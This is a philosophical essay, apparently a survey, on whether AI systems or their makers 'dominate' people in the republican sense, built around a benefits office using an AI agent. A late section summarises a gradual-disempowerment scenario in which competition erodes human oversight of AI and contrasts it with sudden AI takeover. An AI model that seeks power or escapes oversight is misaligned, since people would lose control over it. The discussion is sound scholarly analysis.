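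- Laws and markets leave companies largely free to release new technology before anyone has regulated it.

The bank has less power over the applicant if other banks would consider her, or if she only wants some spare cash rather than a home for her family. It also has less power if it has made one person answerable for everything the program produces.

An obvious objection is that many people contribute to such a program and hardly any of them has much influence on it. Maas replies that we should consider them together. But on Pettit's theory, a collection of people dominates someone only if it is organised, or at least ready to act together. Programmers who wrote free software that the bank's program uses may never have heard of the bank. The bank and the firm that sold it the program are both organised, so each is a better candidate for dominator than "the shapers" as a whole. Maas moves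 in this direction in her conclusion, limiting the dominators to people with a real say in whether a system is developed or deployed. This excludes the poorly paid workers who label the training data, although many systems could not exist without them.

### Whether the systems or their developers dominate

Maas's wording varies on who has arbitrary power. In the summary of her thesis, developers and deployers have it over everyone else, while in her 2024 abstract, AI systems have it. The thesis chapter on the same subject uses both wordings. In a footnote, she says we can think of an algorithmic system as an agent because, unlike a tree or a mountain, it changes its state depending on whom it interacts with. A few pages later, she explains that calling technology an agent that dominates is only "a short-hand", since we can't separate what a system does from the people who build, use and interpret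 it.

The test in the footnote is too weak to justify more than a shorthand. A door with a card reader opens for some people and stays shut for others, but it isn't an agent.

The difference hardly matters for Maas's purposes, because however she words the complaint, she wants laws that force developers to take account of the people their systems affect. Saying that a system did something is harmless shorthand as long as we can restate it as a claim about people. If the trained risk score puts the woman above the cut-off, "the system stopped her payments" just means that the office stopped them, using a cut-off it had picked. Restating the claim is harder when the AI agent decides that a boyfriend who stays three nights a week counts as a partner, because the office had no view on that question. We can still say that the office stopped her payments, but only in the sense that an employer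 does whatever its staff do.

### A whip, a trained dog and an overseer

Suppose a slaveholder has a whip, a trained dog and a hired overseer. The whip does nothing unless he swings it, so the slaves fear it only because they fear him. The dog chases runaways and stops when he whistles. It picks its own path and may bite someone when he would have preferred it to bark, but it mostly does what he wants. He tells the overseer only to bring in the cotton by November. The overseer decides for himself whom to watch, whose excuses to believe and whom to punish.

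The slaveholder uses all three for his own purposes and can get rid of any of them, so all three are his instruments. But the slaves also have reason to fear the overseer himself. To apply Kolodny's test, suppose the overseer takes a dislike to one of the slaves while the slaveholder's wishes stay the same. If the overseer can now make that slave's life miserable, he has a power of his own, even if he fears dismissal. Since someone can serve one person while dominating others, the instrument view's second claim doesn't follow from its first. Even if the office dominates the woman through its AI agent, the agent may also be her master.

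One reply is that the overseer's power is only delegated, since the slaveholder can take it back. But a colonial governor's power is also delegated, and the colonists have to live under it until the king recalls him. As with the AI agent and the officials above it, much depends on when the superior steps in. An overseer who has to ask permission for each punishment is little more than the slaveholder's instrument, but one whose employer lives abroad and reads a single harvest report each year can rule almost as a king does.

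Another reply is that an overseer has wages to earn and perhaps grudges to settle, whereas an AI agent pursues only the task it was given. But a slaveholder who cares only about money is still a master, and an overseer who cared only about the harvest would be no different. An AI agent resembles such an overseer if it has discretion and enough of a will to exercise it, though the comparison can't show that it has a will. The risk score is still much more like the whip because it has no discretion.

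Aytac contrasts someone who persuades a master to mistreat his slave with someone who gains the power to hurt the slave directly. He thinks the second case is worse, other things being equal, because it gives the slave another independent source of domination to resist. He is comparing corporate lobbying with the power of social media companies, but his point also applies to the overseer. Once the overseer can punish on his own judgment, staying on good terms with the slaveholder is no longer enough to keep a slave safe.

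### Control by the owner and control by those affected

Maas uses the example of a horse rider to explain what it means to control a power. As long as the horse is going where she wants, the rider doesn't have to touch the reins, but she can turn it when it goes the wrong way. If she can no longer steer, she goes wherever the horse goes, even if it happens to be taking her home. Maas is describing the control that people should have over those with power over them. An owner can have the same control over an AI system while the people it affects have none.

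If the manager of the benefits office can stop the AI agent with a switch on his desk, the system remains his instrument, but the switch gives the woman no control over him. In an office that answers to nobody, a perfectly obedient system would leave her worse off than an unreliable one might, because the manager could carry out any policy he liked without any clerk's agreement. Maas says that control by a third party is not enough, and that the people subject to a power must somehow control it themselves.

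Arrangements that seem to give affected people control may still depend on the owner's permission. Facebook set up an Oversight Board that can overturn its decisions about posts, but Aytac points out that such channels depend on the goodwill of the company's executives. Maas objects similarly to the European Union's AI Act, which asks companies to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and largely lets them decide when that is. She thinks consultation reduces domination only if the people consulted can force developers to act on what they say.

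The owner's control can still be useful to the people affected. Suppose voters throw out a minister because the office has been suspending payments too readily. This helps the woman only if the new minister can make the system behave differently. If he can't, nobody controls the system, even though the voters control the minister.

Claimants can also have control that does not depend on the owner's control. For example, the law could let any claimant keep her payments until an independent tribunal had heard her case. This would protect the woman even if nobody at the office could predict what the AI agent would do next.

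### Outcomes that nobody foresaw or wanted

The instrument view is less convincing when a system does something none of the people behind it intended. Maas's loan program might learn to reject applicants with a certain postcode because the bank refused most earlier applicants who had it. If the bank then trains the program on the program's own refusals, the pattern reinforces itself. It is hard to describe these refusals as the bank getting its way if nobody there foresaw the pattern and the bank would have preferred to lend to these applicants.

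Aytac's case is different. A company that wants people to stay on its site may not want them to hate one another, but if it learns that its algorithm has this effect and keeps using it, it has accepted the effect in order to keep them there. Maas's more serious example is the suggestion that Facebook's recommendation systems contributed to genocide in Myanmar, which she thinks no one would have foreseen when the company began.

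Defenders of the instrument view can reply that choosing to deploy a power you can't direct is itself an exercise of power. A farmer who puts a bull in a field with a public footpath chooses to expose walkers to it, even though he doesn't choose which walker it will charge. He could also put the bull somewhere else. Similarly, the bank chose to act on the program's results, and it can stop doing so.

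The reply is enough to show that the bank still dominates its applicants. Domination requires only that the bank can refuse them as it pleases, and it could do that before it had the program. The bank keeps this power even when it didn't want a particular refusal.

But the reply doesn't show that the bank is the only dominator. The farmer decides whether walkers have to face the bull, but not what it does when they are in the field. If the bull formed opinions of people and could be won over, walkers would have good reason to keep the goodwill of both the farmer and the bull. For the same reason, the office's decision to deploy its AI agent doesn't determine whether the agent also has power over the woman.

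The reply also assumes that the owner can reverse the decision. If the farmer can no longer get the bull out of the field, we can blame him for putting it there, but pleading with him is pointless. Similarly, an office that had dismissed its clerks and couldn't pay anyone without its software would be responsible for the woman's situation but would have lost much of its power to change it.

### Legal attribution

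Courts can hold people responsible for what an AI system does without deciding whether it has a mind. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), propose treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attributing their conduct to human principals, the people on whose behalf they act. They argue that the law has always used intent to allocate responsibility, not simply to describe someone's thoughts. In the 1954 Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court held a man to the sale of his farm, although he said he had signed the agreement as a joke, because his words and conduct had given the buyer reason to think he was serious.

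The law of agency also binds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. American statutes allow software to make a contract that no person has reviewed, and Gervais and Nay say that the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent. This resembles the reply about the farmer and his bull, but it concerns who is bound by a contract, not who has power over whom.

Gervais and Nay do not think the software is passive. In fifty trials, they asked an AI agent to build a working server and put obstacles in its way, such as missing components, refused permissions and corrupted settings. The agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is the kind of behaviour that Bennett's unity condition requires, in which a system tries different means to the same end, although one programming task is a narrow basis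 for conclusions about AI agents in general. Gervais and Nay can accept this and still attribute the agent's conduct to people, because they treat whether a system should have legal rights or personhood as a separate question from who should answer for what it does.

For the same reason, we can't use their proposal to determine who dominates whom. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the law may make his employer pay, even though no manager could have turned the wheel. Similarly, a law that made the slaveholder liable for everything his overseer did would give him a motive to restrain the overseer, but until he did so, the slaves would still have to placate the overseer. Someone may also have power over others that the law has never attributed to him.

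Liability can reduce domination if it gives the people affected an enforceable right. Maas thinks it shifts some power towards them, but she points out that harm from an opaque system is hard to prove. A bias may appear only in statistics about thousands of loan applicants, so that no individual applicant can show that it caused her rejection. Even a strong claim may take a long time to decide. If the woman in the flat sues the office and wins after two years, the court will have established who was responsible for stopping her payments, but she will have spent those two years trying to meet the system's criteria.

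## Rule by automated systems with no one's will behind them

If an AI system has no will, giving it an official's job might make people freer. Sparks and Jayaram develop this idea into an argument for "rule by automation". They use the phrase for any automated process that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from cameras that fine drivers for running red lights to programs that decide who gets bail. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

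1. Officials who have discretion over people dominate them.
2. Automated systems have neither wills nor intentions, so they cannot dominate anyone.
3. So replacing officials' discretion with automated systems reduces domination.

### Officials' discretion

Republicans value the rule of law because it stops rulers from doing as they please. But someone has to decide which law covers a case, what it means and what it requires. Sparks and Jayaram think citizens are subject to that person's will whenever the law leaves the answer open.

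Pettit denies that an official's discretion always amounts to domination. As Sparks and Jayaram present his view, discretion is harmless if people can contest decisions and have abuses punished, if the official is trustworthy by local standards, if citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official, and if those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. People who lose out can then attribute it to "tough luck". In his 2026 paper, Pettit gives the example of a public decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. The decision passes the tough-luck test if a properly working system would have reached it even without hostility from anyone in authority toward the residents.

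Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of police searches. Suppose a law that meets all of Pettit's conditions lets officers search anyone they reasonably suspect. "Reasonable suspicion" is vague, so other authorities will often defer to the officer. Sparks and Jayaram think the person searched is still at the officer's mercy, and expect anyone who has been through it to agree. This appeal to experience is not decisive, since a search can be humiliating even if the officer had no choice about it. But the example does show a weakness in relying on complaints, which come after the search.

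Pettit might answer that a state can't enforce its laws without some discretion, and that unenforced laws would leave citizens free to dominate one another. Sparks and Jayaram reply that machines have made human discretion avoidable. They argue that an automated system has no will, that it treats like cases alike, and that if it is transparent enough, people can learn its rules in advance and plan their lives around them. It also has no moods, and nobody needs to flatter it.

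Automation can also remove the benefits of discretion. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) warns that automating disability-benefit decisions may make them faster and more consistent while removing the caseworker's power to respond to claimants' experiences. Sparks and Jayaram consider a similar defence of discretion and answer that it shows only that discretion can lead to better decisions. A wise master may also make good decisions for his slave. Their reply is fair, but they overlook that explaining herself to a caseworker may be the only influence a claimant has over her case.

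### Whether the system is only a tool

Sparks and Jayaram answer the instrument view by comparing automated systems with laws. Legislators can also use laws to impose their will on others, which legal theorists call "rule *by* law" as opposed to the rule of law. Even rule by law is better than rule by officials who decide each case as they like. Lovett, whom they quote, observes that people living under public rules know where they stand and don't have to curry favour with the powerful. A legislator who writes a harsh rule about savings has not singled anyone out.

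Sparks and Jayaram accept that this improvement is not enough. They imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. If citizens have no influence over the choice of bank officials, customers can't contest refusals, and the reasons for refusing are not ones everyone could accept, the algorithm "would simply transmit the will of its creators". A public system could avoid this under three conditions:

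- The people's representatives, or those to whom they delegate authority, introduce it.
- Citizens can contest its decisions.
- It gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

Because of these conditions, *Digital Domination*, which argues that AI already threatens republican liberty, treats their argument as compatible with its own.

The second condition creates a difficulty because an appeal to a human being reintroduces discretion. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals too. They add that automating only the first decision would still help, because a decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it.

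A more serious problem is that automation may just move discretion from clerks to coders. Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, warns of a "rule of coders". Legal terms can have several meanings, and whoever turns them into code has to choose one. A clerk makes such choices case by case, so if she takes an unusually strict view of what counts as living with a partner, only her own caseload suffers. Every claimant in the country may suffer if a coder takes that view, because coders choose in advance for everyone.

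Smuha also points out that a few clicks can change a system's settings almost instantly, without anyone noticing. This undermines the advantage Lovett describes, because people know where they stand only if the rules are public and fairly stable. It also undermines the conditions for public control, since nobody can contest a change they haven't heard about. American Affairs' *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* goes further and argues that automated decisions are attractive partly because they protect the powerful from popular pressure.

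Sparks and Jayaram can reply that such a system would fail their conditions, but their conclusion then depends heavily on public control. Replacing the official who would otherwise decide the case with a machine that has no will removes one possible dominator. Whether the people who control the machine dominate the claimant depends on who controls *them*, a question republicans already ask about ministers and legislators.

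### Whether domination needs a will

Another objection is that people can still be dominated when no one's will is behind the system. Republicans who think structures can dominate, such as Dorothea Gädeke, would agree. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao similarly argues that slavery is objectionable because the law declares the slave the master's inferior, not because it lets the master interfere with the slave.

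Sparks and Jayaram concede that if views like these are right, republicans have no special reason to favour automation. They then argue that automation is good for equality too, because an official can interpret a rule in bad faith to serve his own ends, whereas a system with no other ends cannot. They also borrow Kolodny's argument that laws inherited from earlier generations don't make the dead our superiors, because we have no continuing social relations with them. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of machines.

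These arguments concern equality between citizens and officials. They are less reassuring about equality among citizens, because a system can disadvantage a group even if no one acts in bad faith. Sparks and Jayaram say designers can reliably restrict a system to acceptable factors, but a trained program may find a substitute for a forbidden factor. Maas's loan program did this when it learned to reject applicants from a certain postcode.

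### Judging the judge

Sparks and Jayaram admit that their conclusion makes them uneasy. They think anyone would be uncomfortable being sent to prison by a machine, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They look for an explanation in "role-reversibility", the idea that rulers and the people they rule should in some sense be able to change places.

Aristotle described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn. Officials who may later be subject to their own decisions have a reason not to be harsh that a machine lacks. But most judges will never be defendants either. Perhaps it is enough that the judge and defendant *could* have had each other's roles, so that both can regard the sentence as one the community imposes on itself. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this, because a society that picked rulers for life by lottery would meet this requirement without being democratic.

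They find a third kind of reversal more promising, in which citizens judge the officials who judge them. Philosophers call resentment, gratitude and similar responses to another person's good or ill will "reactive attitudes". Officials are susceptible to them, and Sparks and Jayaram think this gives citizens a subtle influence over how officials apply the law. This reversal also expresses equality. In a caste system, by contrast, members of lower castes may not blame the upper-caste members who judge them.

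We can criticise a machine's decisions, but Sparks and Jayaram think it makes no sense to resent or reproach the machine. We could blame its designer, but she may plausibly say that she couldn't have foreseen the particular case. They are not sure how much we lose when we have no one to resent. Someone who learns that a bureaucrat was only following orders has also lost a target for blame, and society may not need the emotional ties that a marriage does.

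Their suggestion that vulnerability to each other's attitudes might itself provide non-domination is hard to accept. A claimant can't safely show resentment to a clerk who will decide her case again next month. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that husbands and wives have long been able to reproach each other in very unequal marriages. Being able to blame an official may be a valuable part of living together as equals, but it gives little protection against his power.

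In a footnote to their claim about blame, they make an exception for "highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will". They accept that people could appropriately resent such a system but set the possibility aside as remote from present concerns. The exception must also apply to their second premise, because such an AI could presumably dominate people too.

### Government without rulers

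The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner considers a more extreme case in "Why not Rule by Algorithms?", his contribution to the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He imagines that governments gradually hand over tasks to algorithms until the algorithms make all political decisions without human supervision. He doesn't expect this to happen soon, but uses the case to find out what would be wrong with it. He makes three assumptions:

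- The algorithms produce significantly better results than human decision-makers.
- They do not form a single mind or an artificial person with its own desires and beliefs. They are a cluster of programs that do different jobs, like those that already run social media sites.
- They are independent enough of their makers not to be tools, and their makers can't control or precisely predict what they will decide.

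The first assumption rules out the complaint that the algorithms govern badly. The second and third rule out the most obvious possible masters, the machine and its makers. Kapelner also supposes that constitutional safeguards prevent serious injustice, whoever or whatever is in charge.

Kapelner then considers the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Reasonable people may suspect that the experts have undetected biases, so experts can't justify their power to everyone merely by pointing to their knowledge. Kapelner thinks this objection fails against the algorithms. People can reasonably suspect that democracy also produces poor results. The suspicion is so damaging to the experts because they would be ruling over their fellow citizens, whereas under the algorithms nobody rules over anybody else. Up to this point, his reasoning is close to that of Sparks and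 Jayaram.

But Kapelner thinks that people would still lose their freedom. He starts from an example in Gwilym Blunt's *On the source, site and modes of domination* (2015), in which a legislator sets up an apartheid system and then dies. Machines that nobody can reprogram go on enforcing his laws impartially. Blunt thinks this may still be domination, even though the machines have no will, the legislator no longer exists, and the privileged group can't change the laws.

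Apartheid's injustice and the dead man's continuing control could each explain why the example is disturbing, so Kapelner removes both. In his revised version, the machines produce good results and make their own decisions, but he thinks the people they govern are still unfree. The case of the kind master has already shown that good treatment doesn't make anyone free, so the remaining question is whose will prevails.

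Kapelner argues that domination usually *mutes* a person's will, so that her choices no longer have any effect, and *replaces* it with someone else's. To show that muting alone is enough to make someone less free, he imagines that an evil scientist implants a chip in Kapelner's brain. Whenever Kapelner would make a decision about his career, the chip switches off his ability to deliberate and picks an option at random. The scientist never learns what Kapelner does and can no longer influence him. No one else's will has replaced his own, but he can't choose work that he finds rewarding, and he seems less free than before.

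Citizens ruled by algorithms would have no say in the terms on which they live together. Not every wish that has no effect makes a person unfree, since nobody is unfree because they can't breathe in outer space. Kapelner distinguishes the rule of algorithms from such cases because people created it and could change it, even if this took a major effort. He would accept a name other than "domination" for this loss of freedom.

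### Muting a will and replacing it

Both papers accept that automated systems of the kind they discuss have no will. They disagree about whether the unfreedom republicans care about always consists in being under *someone else's* will. Sparks and Jayaram's conclusion depends on this premise, though they don't state it. If it is true, removing the other person's will removes the problem. If Kapelner is right, people can be unfree because their own will counts for nothing, and removing the official who used to overrule them doesn't make it count.

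The chip example gives only limited support to Kapelner's view. If a brain tumour had the same effect on the man, we would probably say he was ill, not unfree. A republican can therefore say that the scientist made him unfree by interfering with his brain, and that the damage has lasted. On this account, whoever handed government over to the algorithms without leaving citizens a way to take it back has taken away their freedom. This still traces unfreedom to an agent, but it doesn't imply that automation makes citizens freer.

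Kapelner's point about outer space also fits awkwardly with Blunt's example, in which nobody can reprogram the machines. If citizens can replace the algorithms, their will still has some effect, because the algorithms govern only as long as the citizens let them. Kapelner could answer that being able to abolish the whole system gives citizens little influence over any particular law.

Sparks and Jayaram disagree with Kapelner less in practice than their titles suggest. They want to automate the application of laws that citizens control, whereas Kapelner objects to algorithms that also make the laws and that nobody supervises. The algorithms he objects to would fail Sparks and Jayaram's conditions for public control. A claimant whose representatives passed the rules, and who can appeal against the result, has not lost her say in Kapelner's sense. She had no vote on her own case when clerks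 handled it either. Kapelner warns, however, that even partial automation can reduce democratic control.

### How far the benefits office fits the argument

The fixed table at the benefits office comes closest to what Sparks and Jayaram have in mind. It has no will, and it leaves no room for discretion once a claimant's details are in the computer. But someone has to enter those details, and if an official decides whether the woman with the boyfriend gets the amount for a single adult, he still has power over her. The office could remove much of this power by publishing a rule that a partner is someone who stays at least four nights a week. The rule might be crude, but she would know it in advance, could campaign against it, and wouldn't have to make a good impression on anyone.

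The trained risk score also has no will and no discretion, but it provides fewer of the other benefits. Although it may free the woman from a suspicious clerk, she can't plan her life around a formula nobody can explain, because she has to guess what will raise her score. It is also hard to ensure that the formula uses only acceptable factors if nobody knows why it gave her 74 points.

The argument doesn't carry over to the AI agent. Sparks and Jayaram assume that automation removes discretion, but the agent still has to decide whether the woman's boyfriend counts as a partner. If discretion is dangerous because it places people under a will, the danger of the agent's discretion depends on whether the agent has one. Sparks and Jayaram claim that automated systems are not agents, but this is hard to maintain if Pettit's table-tidying robot is one, and their footnote excludes any system with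 something equivalent to a will. Kapelner's second assumption excludes an artificial person, which he says would be no different from a human ruler for these purposes. So neither paper shows that an agent with a will would leave the woman freer than a clerk does.

If the agent does have a will, replacing the clerk with it gives the claimant a different master. The new one doesn't get tired or hungry, and it may be more even-tempered. But if the same system handles every claim in the country, she can't hope that her next application will reach someone more sympathetic.

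If the agent has no will, Sparks and Jayaram are right that it can't dominate the claimant, but she still lacks several of the advantages they promise. The agent may treat two similar claimants differently, and she still has a reason to be deferential. Pettit's tough-luck test gives a similar result. If the agent suspends her payments because she missed a call, she can't tell herself that the rules would have gone against her anyway, since she might still have her rent if she had answered.

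## Domination by structures and the place of AI in them

If the AI agent at the benefits office has no will, an agent-centred republican must either find a person or organisation behind it who dominates the woman in the flat, or conclude that nobody does. Other republicans think that laws, markets or customs could dominate her even if no person or organisation does.

According to *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, political theorists use the idea of "structural domination" to draw attention to arbitrary power that comes from social or economic processes beyond any individual agent's control. If structures can dominate, an AI system might help to make people unfree without being an agent, but that would not by itself make the system a dominator.

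### Having to find some master

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch found an early version of the idea among the "labour republicans", nineteenth-century American activists who combined labour politics with republican ideals. They objected both to individual bosses and to an economy in which a few people owned the land, tools and materials that everyone needed for work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint in a labour journal of the time that the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master".

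When a worker has left one employer and not yet found another, no employer has power over her. She can turn down any particular job, but she can't turn down all of them if she wants to eat. Gourevitch thinks she is already unfree. He traces her unfreedom to the unequal control of productive assets, since she has no boss yet who could be the cause. Pettit would say she only faces a risk of domination.

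Gourevitch's argument also applies to the woman in the flat, whose benefit allowed her to turn down a job with an employer she distrusted. When the AI agent suspends her payments, she may have to work for whoever will hire her. The suspension matters because it forces her to find a master, whether or not the agent is one itself. Whether the system has a will makes no difference to this argument, since a fixed table that halved everyone's benefit would have the same effect. AI systems can also be productive assets, and then it matters who owns them and whether others can earn a living without the owners' permission.

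William Clare Roberts finds a different theory in Karl Marx. As the encyclopedia presents his reading, market forces affect people's deliberation much as a master does. A slave can't act on his own view of what is worth doing because he has to do what his master wants, and a producer can't act on hers because she has to make whatever is most profitable or lose her business to competitors who do. She can't effectively challenge the market by bringing out a better or cheaper product, since that is still competing within it.

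Suppose a software firm wants to sell the benefits office a system that telephones every claimant before it suspends a payment. A rival offers a cheaper system that suspends payments first, and the office buys it to meet its budget. On the instrument view, the office and perhaps the rival firm would hold the resulting power over claimants. On Roberts's reading of Marx, the firms are also subject to the market's power, and the market's pressure reaches claimants through the AI system.

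The market resembles a master in how it affects the producer's deliberation, but less so in exposing her to what someone else might come to want, because a market can't be flattered or take a dislike to anyone. Republicans who think this exposure is what is wrong with slavery can therefore regard market pressure as a different evil, though it may be just as serious.

### The mugger in the park

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that even domination by one person over another depends on social structure. She imagines a mugger who points a gun at a woman in a park and threatens to shoot unless she hands over her valuables. The woman is at his mercy, since he may shoot her even if she obeys, and Pettit says that the mugger dominates her.

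Gädeke then asks whom else the mugger dominates. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, he dominates even a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, which seems far too broad. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination depends on what he does and no longer differs from interference. Pettit's requirement that a dominator be aware of its power narrows the group to the people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke doesn't think this solves the problem.

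Her solution is to count only a *robust* capacity to interfere as domination. A robust capacity persists when circumstances change because laws, customs and other people's behaviour support it. An *opportunistic* capacity depends on favourable circumstances, such as an empty park, and disappears when they change.

Suppose the park is in a sexist society where people consider mugging women normal and don't punish it. The mugger dominates the women he has noticed, including those he isn't pointing his gun at. He could overpower the men in the park just as easily, but he doesn't dominate them, because he would be punished for it. In a society without such norms, an ordinary criminal who has so far evaded the police is a danger to everyone in the park but dominates nobody. The encyclopedia gives a related example in which a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. The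 escaped man has the slaveholder at his mercy for a few minutes, but the law still treats the escaped man as property.

Interpersonal domination therefore involves more than two parties. Gädeke borrows the term "peripheral agents" for the people who sustain a dominator's power without having it themselves, such as neighbours who accept the norms and act on them. She also treats domination as a position rather than an action, so a husband who resents his privileges still dominates his wife if society gives him power over her.

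Gädeke argues that a mugger who holds a gun to someone's head restricts her freedom of choice but does not dominate her, because she keeps her status as a free person as long as her society would vindicate it. This may seem a perverse thing to tell the victim, but it is plausible for a brief robbery. It is harder to accept for a long kidnapping. Gädeke describes that as a possible limiting case and adds that we should ask why the neighbours noticed nothing and the police did not respond.

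Her distinction helps to separate an AI system's passing power from its standing power. If a hacker used an AI agent to stop the woman's payments and officials restored them the next morning, the agent's power would be opportunistic, even if the episode frightened her. The office's own agent has robust power because the law authorises the suspension, the bank carries it out, and the landlord can evict her for not paying. But this dependence on other people and rules also makes it odd to say that the software has the power by itself.

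The same point applies to an AI agent that treats groups differently. The encyclopedia describes Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to beat up only black children. Shapiro thinks a theory that focuses on what the bully could do misses the difference between his victims and the other children. An AI agent that can suspend anyone's benefits may likewise suspend mainly those of migrants. For Gädeke, whom the agent helps to dominate depends not only on its power to suspend benefits but also on whether migrants can get a hearing when they object.

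### Unequal standing without a master

Gädeke thinks structures can also make a person unfree when nobody in particular has power over her. A woman in the sexist society might work at a helpdesk for women, live in a women's housing project and avoid relationships with men. She would still see advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars, and hear remarks about her own body in the street. Other people would keep defining what it means to be a woman, and she would have little authority to contradict them. Gädeke calls this "systemic domination".

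Where Pettit would see only a risk, Gädeke thinks this woman, like a dominated wife, already lacks the standing to make others take her seriously. But Gädeke attributes the system's power to the countless people who repeat the same norms in their daily lives, not to anything over and above them, so she says that systemic domination is "not agent-less".

*Republicanism and Structural Domination* (Hasan 2021) gives structures a larger role, arguing that all domination is domination by institutions. On this view, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. According to the encyclopedia, Hasan holds that individuals as such never dominate anyone. For example, a mob boss who collects protection money uses force but does not dominate, because nobody regards his demands as legitimate.

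These theories give different answers about the benefits office. Suppose officials, newspapers and neighbours all assume that people on benefits are probably cheating. On Gädeke's view, claimants may be systemically dominated before the office buys any software. A risk score trained on past investigations would tend to be high for the kinds of people officials used to suspect, and officials would take a high score as a reason for more suspicion. The software would then help to reproduce the claimants' low standing, as peripheral agents do. But Gädeke regards status as a practice between human beings, so she might classify the software as something peripheral agents use rather than as a peripheral agent itself.

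Hasan's theory would focus on the rules that let the office stop a payment before hearing the claimant. If the trained formula determines who loses money, it is arguably one of those rules. "The risk score dominates claimants" could then be true in the sense in which labour law dominates workers, without implying that the score has aims. It would be false if it meant that claimants had a computer as their master.

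Nicholas Vrousalis's theory of capitalism suggests another role for AI. It includes a *regulator*, which may be an agent or a norm, alongside the dominator and the dominated. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* describes workers as facing capitalist "bailiffs", but treats the regulation of that relation as essential to explaining their domination. An AI system that decides who may keep their benefits, and so who has to accept whatever job comes up, could be such a regulator, though the employers would still be the dominators.

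In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) extends this into a general warning against judging algorithms as isolated decision-makers that each face one person. A hiring algorithm, for example, affects everything that having a job makes possible. Naudts also argues that automated systems do more than copy existing prejudices, because they apply the same classification more uniformly and make it easy to store, share and reuse. A fraud label can follow the woman to a bank or a letting agency, whereas an official's suspicion may stay in one file.

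"The AI dominates her" is therefore a poor guide to what should change. If the office replaced its AI agent with clerks who shared the public's view of claimants, she would still have to overcome the assumption that she was lying.

### Digital platforms

Bernd Hoeksema's *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (2025) uses structural theories to explain the power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Uber. It begins with a case that seems to need no such theory, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk dismissed about half the staff, restored banned accounts and briefly banned several journalists. He then asked users whether he should step down as head of the company. More than 17 million people voted, and 57.5% said yes. He stepped down as chief executive some months later but kept the company.

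Because a new owner would have had the same powers, Hoeksema argues for a "radical republicanism" that looks beyond the owners to the conditions that gave them those powers. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so the largest tends to grow at the others' expense. Investors accept years of losses because they expect the winner to control something everyone needs. Governments then come to depend on the winners too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many European governments used infrastructure from Google and Apple for their contact-tracing apps.

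Hoeksema adds a form of power that the political theorist Michael Thompson calls "constitutive domination", which shapes people's values and habits more than their particular choices. Someone who clicks "accept" on privacy notices every day may come to regard exchanging personal data for services as the way things are. This makes consent a weak safeguard. The right to leave is also weak if the user's school or health service relies on the same company.

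For these reasons, Hoeksema thinks republicans should give priority to changing how the digital world is built and owned. In this account, AI systems are part of the structure even if they have no will, because their designs and training data shape what people can do, and a few large companies control most of the data, expertise and computing power needed to make them.

Hoeksema argues convincingly that replacing an owner is not enough. The argument is less effective as a case for domination without a dominator, because the structures Hoeksema describes give power to identifiable companies. Hoeksema remains agnostic about whether structures themselves dominate people or only help agents to do so, and does not need to settle that question.

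### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a dominator is harder to name. It argues that people could lose most of their influence over society through small steps, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, rather than through the sudden AI takeover described in many discussions of AI risk.

They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests reasonably well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for one another.

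If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. As people earn less, their spending has less influence on what firms produce, and strikes put less pressure on employers. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies instead of its citizens' wages has less reason to give those citizens a say. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still.

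The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask how far social systems give people what they want, and explicitly set aside whether those systems are ethical or just. Their argument is not a republican one, but republicans could still worry about people who live well in an economy they can't direct, since their comfort would depend on a process they don't control. For an agent-centred republican, this would be domination only if some company, state or AI system had the power to take that comfort away. Roberts's reading of Marx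 fits the scenario more closely, because competition would force managers to give up oversight even if they all wanted to keep it. Gädeke's theory fits less easily because it concerns norms that raise some people above others, whereas this scenario could leave nearly everyone without influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That progress depends on laboratories, power stations and paying customers, and social upheaval could disrupt all of them. Even if progress stalled, however, people might already have lost some of their influence.

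### Whether structures dominate or only help

Pettit and Lovett think structures only *facilitate* domination by agents. Lovett imagines an island where a few masters dominate many slaves. One day the masters repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may be malnourished for years, but Lovett thinks their domination ends when the masters go.

Defenders of the facilitation view can use a distinction from Gwilym Blunt, whose example of machines that go on enforcing apartheid laws influenced Kapelner. The *source* of domination is whatever gives the dominator power, such as a weapon or a law. The *site* is where the domination takes place, for example between a husband and wife. On their view, marriage law is a source of the husband's power, but only the relation between the couple is a site of domination. Blunt himself allows that a site can also be systemic, as when an institution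 dominates a person.

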